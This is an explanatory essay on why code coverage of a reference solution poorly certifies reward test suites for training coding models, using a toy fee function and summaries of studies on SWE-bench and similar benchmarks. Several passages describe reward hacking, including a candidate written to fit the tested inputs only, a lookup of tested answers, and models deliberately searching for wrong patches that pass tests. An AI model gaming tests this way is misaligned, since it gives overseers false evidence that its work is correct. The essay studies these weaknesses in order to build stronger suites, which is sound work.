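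A test suite can pass an incorrect candidate (a wrong pass) or reject a correct one (a wrong rejection). Covering the reference solution doesn't rule out either mistake, and it doesn't limit how many inputs a candidate can get wrong and still pass.

### Three wrong programs

Suppose the task is to write the delivery-charge function, and the correct `fee` is the reference solution. Here are three incorrect candidates:

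```
def no_members(total, member):
    if total >= 50:
        return 0
    return 5

def only_twenty(total, member):
    if total == 20 and not member:
        return 5
    return 0

def surcharge(total, member):
    f = 5
    if total >= 50 or member:
        f = 0
    if total > 90:
        f = 9
    return f
```

The first program leaves out free delivery for members, which is the fault of omission described earlier. The second charges 5 for a non-member's order of exactly 20 and nothing for any other order. The third is the reference solution with two extra lines that charge 9 for orders above 90.

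The table shows their results on the five tests used so far: T1 (60, non-member), T2 (20, non-member), T3 (20, member), T4 (50, non-member) and T5 (60, member).

| Candidate | Tests it passes | Inputs it gets wrong | Branch coverage of the candidate's own code |
|---|---|---|---|
| `no_members` | all except T3 | 50 of 200 | 100% |
| `only_twenty` | all five | 49 of 200 | 100% |
| `surcharge` | all five | 18 of 200 | 75% |

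T1 and T2 alone give the reference solution full branch coverage, and all three candidates pass them. The five tests together give it 100 percent line, branch, MC/DC, multiple-condition and path coverage. They also kill all three mutants that any test can kill, but two of the wrong candidates still pass all five tests.

A much worse candidate could look up the right answers for the five tested inputs and return 7 for everything else. It would pass all five tests and be wrong on the other 195 inputs. The same trick works against any finite suite. The only certain limit on a passing candidate's errors is the number of untested inputs, which doesn't depend on coverage.

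Full branch coverage of the reference solution gives a weaker guarantee. If the tests check exact results, they reject any candidate that, for at least one branch of the reference solution, is wrong on every input that takes that branch. For example, a candidate that always charged 5 would fail T1.

For candidates that are wrong on only part of a branch, the result depends on which inputs the tester chose. In the reference solution, the decision is true for 150 inputs and false for 50. If the tester drew one random input from each branch, the suite would reject `no_members` 33 percent of the time, `surcharge` 12 percent of the time and `only_twenty` 98 percent of the time.

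`only_twenty` is unlikely to pass a suite by accident. It passes because it fits the particular order that T2 uses. A model that can see or guess the tests could write such a program deliberately, and a reward for passing would not discourage it.

### Measuring coverage of the candidate

A developer could measure how much of each candidate the tests run. This would flag `surcharge`, because no test reaches the line `f = 9`. Coverage of the reference solution can't show that this line is untested, because the reference solution doesn't contain it.

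But an unexecuted line doesn't prove that a candidate is wrong. A correct candidate might include a check for negative totals that the tests never trigger. Treating low coverage as a failure would penalize the model for writing such checks, so low coverage is better used as a reason to run more tests.

Coverage of the candidate also can't reveal missing code, such as the membership rule that `no_members` lacks. Here it is better to measure the reference solution, because MC/DC of `fee` requires a test like T3. Coverage of the reference solution can therefore point to requirements that a candidate omits, while coverage of the candidate can point to behaviour that it adds. Neither helps with `only_twenty`, where the tests fully cover both programs.

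Tambon, Chenouard and colleagues (*Prompt Coverage Adequacy*, 2026) propose measuring coverage of the task description instead. They split the description into requirements and increase a language model's attention to one requirement while it assesses a test. If this raises the probability the model assigns to the test, they count the requirement as covered.

Tests written with this guidance revealed 49 percent of the faults in HumanEval, a set of short Python problems, and 57 percent of those in LiveCodeBench, another set of programming problems. Tests guided by code coverage revealed 18 and 24 percent, respectively. This supports choosing tests from the requirements, as aviation developers do, although a description can also leave requirements out.

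### Scoring suites on wrong programs

A more direct way to assess a suite is to run it on programs known to be wrong. *Can LLMs Generate High-Quality Test Cases for Algorithm Problems?* (2025) scores a suite by the share of incorrect submissions that at least one of its tests detects, and calls this share "coverage", although the score does not measure which lines run. *Rethinking Verification for LLM Code Generation* (2025) adds a stricter score, which is 1 if the suite rejects every known wrong solution to a problem and 0 otherwise.

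The three candidates above and the version of `fee` with `total > 50` make a collection of four wrong programs:

| Suite | Branch coverage of the reference solution | Wrong programs rejected |
|---|---|---|
| T1, T2 | 100% | 0 of 4 |
| (95, non-member), (30, non-member) | 100% | 2 of 4 |
| T1 to T5 | 100% | 2 of 4 |

The two tests in the second row reject `surcharge` and `only_twenty`. T1 to T5 reject the other two programs. A suite of all seven tests would reject all four.

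*Is Your Code Generated by ChatGPT Really Correct?* (Liu, Xia and colleagues, 2023) provided an early comparison of these ways of choosing tests. Its system, EvalPlus, extended HumanEval, whose 164 problems averaged fewer than 10 tests each. For each problem, ChatGPT wrote about 30 initial inputs, and a program repeatedly changed them to produce about 1,000 more. The reference solutions supplied the expected results.

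One incorrect program that passed the original tests was supposed to return the sorted common elements of two lists. It sorted them correctly, then converted the list to a set, which doesn't preserve order. On the original tests, the elements happened to come out in the right order. The task didn't call for this conversion, so a developer could not have found the fault by looking for untested lines in a correct solution.

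The full set of tests was slow to run, so Liu and colleagues tried keeping only the tests they needed to meet one of three goals:

- run every branch that the full set ran
- kill every mutant of the reference solution that the full set killed
- reject every wrong program from other language models that the full set rejected

For the third goal, they left out programs written by the model they were evaluating. The table shows the results for GPT-4, which wrote one program per problem. The last column is calculated from the pass rates.

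| Tests | Average per problem | GPT-4's pass rate | Wrong passes exposed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original tests | 9.6 | 88.4% | – |
| Plus tests kept for branches | 11.3 | 86.0% | 4 |
| Plus tests kept for mutants | 11.4 | 82.9% | 9 |
| Plus tests kept for other models' wrong programs | 13.8 | 78.7% | 16 |
| Plus tests kept for all three goals | 16.1 | 78.0% | 17 |
| All tests | 764 | 76.2% | 20 |

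Branch coverage required fewer than two extra tests per problem, probably because the original tests already ran most branches. Those extra tests exposed only 4 of the 20 incorrect programs that had passed the original tests. Tests chosen to detect mutants exposed more than twice as many with almost the same number of tests, though for a few weaker models they did slightly worse than tests chosen to cover branches.

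Tests chosen for other models' wrong programs did best, partly because there were more of these tests. They also had an advantage because language models often make the same mistakes, so a test that rejects one model's program may reject another's. This advantage could shrink if a new model made different mistakes.

Liu and colleagues also found defects in 18 of the reference solutions, or 11 percent. One, which checks whether a date is valid, rejected 31 December because it was missing a pair of brackets. If a developer had added that date as a test and copied the expected result from the reference solution, the suite would have rejected every correct candidate.

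A score based on known wrong programs also depends on how those programs were identified. Xie, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Coding Agents as Test-Suite Auditors*, examined the official tests of AtCoder, a programming-contest site. Submissions that the tests had already rejected would be a poor sample for finding gaps in those tests, so the researchers also examined 20,375 submissions that the tests had accepted, for 106 problems.

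A coding agent wrote tests for each problem from its description and one human solution, without seeing the official tests or the submissions. The researchers used the outputs that eight accepted solutions agreed on as the expected results. Where the outputs disagreed, the researchers used slow but simple programs to find the correct one. They discarded inputs that broke the problem's rules.

This exposed 589 wrong submissions, or 2.9 percent, spread over 74 of the problems. Five agents together exposed 906. Grouping near-identical code still left 578 groups, so few of the 589 programs were near-copies of one another. The official tests also rejected 1,136 submissions that the first agent's tests missed, so the two sets of tests caught partly different mistakes, as the two suites for `fee` did.

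### Adding tests to SWE-bench

The same problem affects larger tasks. SWE-bench Verified is a benchmark of 500 real issues, such as bug reports, from open-source Python projects. An AI agent receives an issue and the project's code, then writes a patch, which hidden tests check. The reference solution is the patch the project's developers wrote.

The hidden tests include at least one that fails on the old code and passes after the developers' patch. Wu, Feng and colleagues (2026) point out in *Patch Correctness in Automated Program Repair* that this shows only that the test distinguishes those two versions. If the old code were `no_members` and the developers' patch changed it to `fee`, T3 would be such a test, but it would also accept `only_twenty`.

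Yu, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-ABS*, strengthened these tests using both coverage and wrong patches. Their procedure, with GPT-5 doing the writing, was:

1. Write new tests from the issue, the developers' patch and the existing tests.
2. Rewrite any test that depends on incidental details of the developers' patch, such as the wording of an error message.
3. Find the lines relevant to the patch by slicing. Starting from the changed lines, a tool looks for lines that set the variables they use and lines that use the variables they set, staying within the same function or class.
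4. Measure which of the relevant lines the tests run, and write tests for the rest.
5. Write plausible but wrong patches that pass the existing tests, and have three language-model judgments decide by majority whether each patch is relevant and really behaves differently.
6. Add tests that reject the wrong patches still passing, and loosen tests that reject patches judged equivalent to the developers'.

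The 30 highest-scoring agents had produced 11,041 patches that passed the original tests. The strengthened suites rejected 2,184 of them, or 19.8 percent. The top agent's score fell from 78.8 to 62.2 percent, which put it in fifth place.

Yu and colleagues also measured how much each stage contributed. A task is strengthened if the new tests reject at least one patch that passed before.

| Tests added | Strengthened tasks | Average fall in agents' scores |
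|---|---|---|
| Initial new tests (steps 1 and 2) | 190 | 10.34 points |
| With tests for uncovered lines (steps 3 and 4) | 198 | 11.30 points |
| With tests against wrong patches (steps 5 and 6) | 251 | 14.56 points |

The tests in the first row account for about 71 percent of the final fall in scores, and they came before any coverage measurement. Looking for uncovered lines strengthened only 8 more tasks, while looking for wrong patches strengthened another 53. The comparison may understate the value of coverage, since the initial tests may already have run most of the relevant lines. The researchers also didn't try the wrong-patch stage without the coverage stage. But the result fits the EvalPlus comparison, in which coverage also soon gave no reason to add tests while many wrong programs still passed.

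An issue from Django, a web framework, shows why covering the changed line was not enough. The developers' patch passes a database password to another program through an environment variable, which has to be text, so it converts the password with `str(passwd)`. The original test runs the line that sets the variable, with or without the conversion, but it uses the password "secret", which is already text. Twenty-five patches without the conversion passed this test but fail one whose password is a number.

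A case from Astropy, an astronomy library, is even closer to `only_twenty`. To resolve the issue, the program must accept commands and the marker for missing data, "NO", in any mix of upper and lower case. One wrong patch accepts only "NO" and "no". The tests used only those two spellings, so the patch passed, though it would fail on "No".

Yu and colleagues also sorted 100 rejected patches by type of mistake. Of these, 47 had faulty logic and 35 were incomplete fixes that handled only the main case. Only 7 had boundary or off-by-one errors, the kind that a mutant imitates by changing `>=` to `>`. Small changes to the reference solution may therefore poorly imitate the mistakes that coding agents make, which could explain why having a model write whole wrong patches helped.

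### Searching for counterexamples

An auditor can examine each patch that passes the suite and look for an input on which it fails, instead of strengthening the suite in advance. *SWE-PROOF* (Ma, Mikek and colleagues, 2026) did this for patches by Claude Opus 4.8, using a language model as the auditor. A counterexample counted only if Claude's patch failed on it and the developers' patch passed.

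On SWE-bench Verified, Claude's patches passed the hidden tests for 425 of the 500 tasks, or 85.0 percent. The audit overturned 134 of those patches, or 31.5 percent, which lowered the pass rate to 58.2 percent. Ma and colleagues report that 26.8 percent of passing patches were overturned, but that figure is the share of all 500 tasks.

The paper's appendix contradicts itself about this experiment, listing one run of the audit but also saying that nobody had run it. However, a separate audit gives a similar figure. After Claude wrote out structured requirements in English, the auditor found confirmed violations in 122 of 421 passing patches, or 29 percent.

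The hidden tests did much worse on SWE-bench Pro, a benchmark with larger tasks. On 242 of its Python tasks, the audit reduced the success rate from 61.2 to 17.4 percent, because about 72 percent of the patches that had passed the hidden tests failed the audit. The developers' patches in the Python part of this benchmark change an average of 146 lines, compared with 14 in SWE-bench Verified. Ma and colleagues suggest that the hidden tests exercise a smaller share of the changed behaviour in larger tasks.

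These percentages are higher than the 19.8 percent in the SWE-ABS study, but they come from different patches and a different method. Finding faults is easier for an auditor that can study one patch at a time than with a fixed test suite that has to work for every patch.

A mathematical proof can give the guarantee that coverage lacks, because it applies to every input that the specification allows. Ma and colleagues wrote formal specifications for all 500 tasks and proved that a reference implementation of each met its specification. Writing the specification is the hard part. When Claude wrote its own, only 46 to 61 percent passed an audit, depending on the verification language. Most of the failures left out part of the required behaviour, so a program can be proved to meet such a specification and still be wrong, much as `no_members` can pass a suite that never tests the membership rule.

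### Different from the reference solution but correct

All these methods judge programs against a reference solution, but a correct program can behave differently from it. Wu and colleagues warn that a difference in behaviour shows that a candidate program is wrong only if the input is allowed and the requirement determines the result. Otherwise, the difference is a reason for a person to look more closely.

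The Django case is debatable because the issue, as Yu and colleagues summarise it, asks for a change in how the program passes the password and doesn't mention passwords that are numbers. The 25 patches are wrong if Django should accept such a password, and the developers' patch suggests it should. The Astropy case is clearer because the issue itself says capitalisation shouldn't matter.

Adding tests to catch incorrect programs can therefore cause correct ones to be rejected. When Yu and colleagues inspected their new tests by hand, they found that those for 53 of the 500 tasks required details specific to the developers' patch. They corrected these tests before calculating the final results. Leaving out the 53 tasks reduces the number of rejected patches from 2,184 to 1,683, which is still 15 percent of those that had passed.

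In another Astropy issue, the developers fixed a misleading error message, and their test requires the new message word for word. A patch with an equally clear message in different words would fail. In one of their own new tests for the same issue, Yu and colleagues replaced an exact match with a check for the important terms, such as the names of the columns involved. The strict and loose versions run the same lines of Astropy, so they have the same coverage, but only the strict one rejects a correct patch for its wording.

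## What a coverage figure can certify about a reward suite

Suppose a developer publishes a set of training tasks and reports that every reward suite reaches 100 percent branch coverage of its reference solution. Someone who trains a model on these tasks might take the figure to mean several things:

| Claim about the suite | Does full coverage of the reference solution support it? |
|---|---|
| It runs the code that the task requires | Yes, as the reference solution writes that code |
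| It rejects wrong candidates | No |
| It accepts correct candidates | No |
| It stays reliable while a model trains against it | No |

A coverage figure supports a modest but useful claim. If the tests check exact results, any candidate that is wrong on every input that reaches some branch will fail.

Hamidi, Konstantinou and colleagues (2026), in *How effective are traditional test criteria at detecting bugs*, measured how often suites built for coverage expose faults in programs written by language models. They collected 73,785 faulty programs, discarded the 43,272 that almost any test would expose, and kept only the hardest fault for each task, which left 6,066. For each criterion they built 100 suites by adding random tests from a large pool until the suite matched the pool's coverage. Suites built for line coverage contained an input that made the faulty program misbehave for 33 percent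 of the faults, compared with 39 percent for branch coverage and 32 percent for mutants.

The suites' assertions detected only 1 to 2 percent of the faults, but that figure is a poor guide to reward suites because the models wrote those assertions for faulty code, whereas a reward suite usually takes its expected results from the reference solution. If those results are right, a reward suite detects every fault that its inputs expose. With the same inputs, it would still miss more than 60 percent of these hard faults. This is an inference, since Hamidi and colleagues did not use the suites as rewards. The miss rate for all faults would be much lower because most of them were easy to expose.

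### The before-and-after check

Developers who turn real bug fixes into training tasks usually rely on a different check, which SWE-bench's hidden tests also meet. At least one test must fail on the original code, and all must pass after the reference patch. *K2-Horizon* (2026), a report on a group of open language models, describes this rule for its coding tasks. Suites often also include tests that pass both before and after the reference patch, to catch patches that break something else.

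Tests without assertions usually fail this check because they pass on the original code too, unless that code crashes. In one task from the image library Pillow, the only test that decided the reward called an image-inverting function but made no assertion about the result. The task passed the check because the original code raised an error, but a patch that removed the error without inverting anything would also pass the test.

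Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Arctic-SWE*, use this example to support the point, which Wu and colleagues also make, that the check separates only two programs. The *Arctic-SWE* researchers applied the check to 21,099 tasks from three public training sets, and 17,861 passed. For each of these, an agent running the model Qwen3.8-27B then wrote two kinds of patch and scored them exactly as training would:

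- Wrong patches that a competent programmer might write after reading only the issue. If one earned full reward, the agent labelled the suite too loose.
- Correct patches that work differently from the reference patch. If one earned nothing, the agent labelled the suite over-restrictive.

| Training set | Tasks that passed the check | Too loose | Over-restrictive | Kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R2E-Gym | 3,515 | 28% | 8% | 59% |
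| SWE-rebench V2 | 5,308 | 22% | 23% | 33% |
| Scale-SWE | 9,038 | 36% | 18% | 40% |
| All | 17,861 | 30% | 18% | 42% |

Most of the other rejected tasks had tests that checked something other than the issue, or a reference patch that did not fully fix the issue. Of the 7,500 tasks that Liu and colleagues kept, 1,233 needed their issue rewritten to state what the tests required.

Scale-SWE used a model to write each issue from the tests, so the issue mentions whatever the tests check. This keeps correct candidates from failing on unstated requirements, but it doesn't help the tests reject wrong ones, which may be why Scale-SWE has the largest share of loose suites.

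Liu and colleagues consider 30 percent a lower bound, because an agent that finds no wrong patch has not proved that none exists. The figure is a lower bound only if the agent labelled its patches correctly. The rewards came from running the tests, but a language model decided which patches were wrong.

### Sorting many candidates

In *SWEPATCHTEST*, Lu, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested suites on real patches submitted by coding agents. The 619 tasks average 45 correct and 89 wrong patches each. Twelve combinations of model and agent software each wrote a suite for every task, and the researchers ran each suite on the original code, the reference patch and all the candidate patches. The table shows three of the best results.

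| Model | Suites that passed the before-and-after check | Suites that also sorted every candidate correctly | Wrong candidates rejected | Correct candidates accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6-sol | 59.3% | 9.2% | 88.6% | 50.2% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 65.1% | 7.9% | 83.7% | 62.2% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 68.2% | 7.1% | 85.9% | 66.8% |

Even for GPT-5.6-sol, only about one in six of the suites that passed the check sorted every candidate correctly. Claude Opus 5's suites passed the check most often but sorted every candidate correctly less often than the other two models' suites, though the difference from GPT-5.6-sol is not statistically significant.

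Sorting every candidate correctly is a strict standard, because a single mistake in about 130 fails the suite. The last two columns are less strict, but they include suites that failed the before-and-after check. A suite that rejected every program, including the reference solution, would raise the share of wrong candidates rejected and lower the share of correct ones accepted.

The labels are also imperfect because Lu and colleagues counted a patch as correct if it passed the official tests. In one task from the web server Caddy, a generated suite accepted a patch labeled wrong because the suite ignored the order of some network addresses. The official tests check that order, but the issue doesn't mention it.

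Neither this study nor *Arctic-SWE* compared suites by coverage, so neither shows how much higher coverage would improve these rates. Both do show that a suite's passing a check on the reference solution is weak evidence of how it will judge other programs, and coverage of the reference solution is another such check.

### Tests that reject correct programs

Coverage can't show that a test is too strict, since strict and loose assertions can run the same lines. *Spec-Test Coverage Gap* (Aggarwal and Hu, 2026) gives an example from Django. According to the issue, a date-selection widget should not crash when someone submits an enormous year. The test passes only if the widget returns the exact text "0-0-0". A patch that returned the submitted values, as the widget already does for other invalid dates, would fix the crash but fail the test.

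Aggarwal and Hu had two language models compare each task's description with its tests. They flagged a task as over-strict only if both models predicted that its tests would reject some reasonable correct patch. Among tasks classified through human review or earlier results, this method flagged 89 percent of the over-strict ones and 4 percent of the sound ones. It flagged 23 percent of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified and 35 percent of those in SWE-bench Pro.

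They then had a model loosen the tests of flagged tasks in SWE-bench Verified and reran 2,186 patches that had failed, and 61 percent passed. That figure probably overstates how many were correct, because loosening a test can also let wrong patches through. When the researchers forced the model to loosen tests that neither judge had flagged, 29 percent of the failed patches passed.

OpenAI found the same problem in two benchmarks. *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* reports that at least 59.4 percent of 138 audited tasks had tests that reject correct solutions. Models often failed the audited tasks, so the rate for the whole benchmark is probably lower. *Separating signal from noise coding evaluations* reports that an automated review found 27.4 percent of the 731 public tasks in SWE-bench Pro to be broken, while human reviewers found 34.1 percent. Over-strict tests were among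 the main causes.

A coverage target could even lead to over-strict tests. Suppose the reference version of `fee` returned −1 for a negative total, although the task never mentions negative totals. Full branch coverage would require a test of that case. If a developer copied the expected result from the reference solution, the test would reject a correct candidate that raised an error instead. None of these studies tested for this effect. It is an inference from how people write such tests, but it fits the 53 tasks in which Yu and colleagues found that their own new tests required details of the developers' patch.

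### A model that trains against the suite

Training reinforces whatever earns the reward, so a suite may be run on wrong programs that an ordinary programmer would be unlikely to write. *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments* (Rajan, 2026) measured how many suites, in a sample of 49 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, accept a wrong patch when a model deliberately looks for one. A patch counted if it passed the tests but behaved differently from the reference patch on at least one input. The last column counts only differences on inputs that the issue describes.

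| Searching model | Could see part of the reference patch | Tasks that accepted a wrong patch | On an input from the issue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | yes | 22.4% | 8.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | yes | 57.8% | 21.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | no | 32.0% | 10.2% |

The figures for Sonnet 5.5 are averages of three runs. The last column is safer to rely on, because a patch that differs from the reference on some other input may be a valid alternative.

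All three rows use the same tests, so any coverage figure would be the same in each row. Yet the share of tasks whose tests accepted a wrong patch more than doubled when a stronger model searched for one. Rajan concludes that this rate depends on both the tests and the searching model, and recommends naming the model and repeating the run. A coverage figure contains no information about the model that will train on the suite, and later models may find wrong patches that the suite accepts even if today's models can't.

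The sample is small and comes from only two projects, Astropy and Django, but later results suggest that the problem extends beyond them. Rajan found wrong patches that passed the tests for 23 of 100 tasks sampled from SWE-bench Pro V2, which engineers had spent 404 hours repairing.

A deliberate search can find patches that pass the tests but that models would not usually submit. Rajan also examined 873 patches that had passed their tests and become training data for a coding model. Of these, 19.4 percent gave a different answer from the reference patch on a case described in the issue. A language model reviewed these differences and judged 6.9 percent of the 873 patches to be wrong fixes.

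How much harm such rewards do is uncertain. *Arctic-SWE* compares two training runs of a 4-billion-parameter model on the same 4,889 tasks, one with the original loose suites and one with suites that an agent had strengthened. The model solved 59.1 percent of SWE-bench Verified after 200 steps with the stronger suites, but never more than 55.5 percent in 350 steps with the original ones. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, a controlled comparison on short Python problems with models of 1 to 1.5 billion parameters, found that training on the leaky suite lowered performance on new problems by only 0.20 percentage points, with an upper bound of 0.75.

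The tasks, models and suites all differed, so the two results don't conflict. Most comparisons in *Arctic-SWE* also use a single run per condition, so their results could partly reflect chance.

### A minimum for changed lines

Coverage can still help developers find weak suites before training starts, especially if they measure only the lines that the reference patch changes. *ADAPT* (2026), a system in which an agent writes tests for proposed code changes, does this as follows:

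1. Run the new tests on the original code and on the changed code.
2. Keep the tests that fail on the original and pass on the changed version.
3. Run only those tests again and record which of the changed lines they execute.
4. Show the agent the lines they missed, so that it can write more tests.

*Multi-SWT-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for tests that reproduce reported bugs, also counts the lines a patch removes, which it checks for in the original code.

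The version of `fee` that omits free delivery for members shows why the second step matters. The patch changes one line, adding `or member` to the decision. T1 and T2 give the repaired function full branch coverage, but both also pass on the original code, so their coverage of the change is zero by *ADAPT*'s method. Adding T3 (20, member), which fails before the patch and passes after it, raises coverage of the change to 100 percent.

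A developer could require a minimum figure of this kind and send back any task below it. The benefit would probably be small, since tests for uncovered lines strengthened only 8 more tasks in *SWE-ABS*. Some changed lines also implement choices that the task leaves open, and exempting those lines would be better than testing them. No study described here has compared models trained with and without such a minimum.

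### Unexecuted lines in a passing candidate

During training, a tool could also flag for human review any new lines in a passing candidate that never ran. Of the three wrong versions of `fee`, this would catch only `surcharge`. The flag should not affect the reward, so that the model has no reason to leave out sensible error checks.

This use is also untested, but it could be tested on the patches that Lu and colleagues collected. Among the patches that pass a suite, researchers could compare the share of new lines left unexecuted in the wrong patches with the share in the correct ones. If the shares were similar, the flag would only waste reviewers' time.

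### Coverage of the specification

Prompt coverage, the share of a task's requirements that have a test, can reveal an untested requirement even if the program contains no code for it. Tambon and colleagues used statistical models that control for the number of tests to examine whether suites with higher prompt coverage detect more wrong programs.

The results are odds ratios. A ratio of 4 means that going from no requirements covered to all of them multiplies the odds of detecting a fault by 4. But the models let the effect shrink with each added test, so the reported ratios strictly apply to a suite of zero tests. The fourth column gives the ratio for a suite of three tests, calculated from the published coefficients.

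| Problems | Model that measured prompt coverage | Reported odds ratio | Odds ratio with three tests | Rise in the chance of detection with three tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval+ | Qwen2.5-Coder | 12.73 | 5.3 | 39 points |
| HumanEval+ | Gemma3 | 3.27 | 1.8 | 15 points |
| LiveCodeBench | Qwen2.5-Coder | 4.04 | 2.4 | 7 points |
| LiveCodeBench | Gemma3 | 4.34 | 2.9 | 9 points |

This is an advantage for small suites, but by the same coefficients it disappears somewhere between 6 and 11 tests, and many reward suites are larger than that. Prompt coverage may be more useful for deciding which tests to write first than for certifying a large finished suite.

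The measure also depends on the language model that computes it, as the two HumanEval+ rows show. Tambon and colleagues used models of 12 and 14 billion parameters on short Python problems. The method needs access to a model's internal attention, which companies that sell closed models do not provide. Nobody has yet shown that it works on issues from large projects, where much of the expected behaviour is in the existing code rather than the description.

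Prompt coverage is used to find requirements that have no tests, a gap that can let incorrect solutions pass. Aggarwal and Hu's method identifies tests that match no requirement, which can cause correct solutions to be rejected. Aviation developers trace requirements to tests and tests back to requirements. Developers of reward suites could do the same by using the two methods together, although neither study tested the combination.
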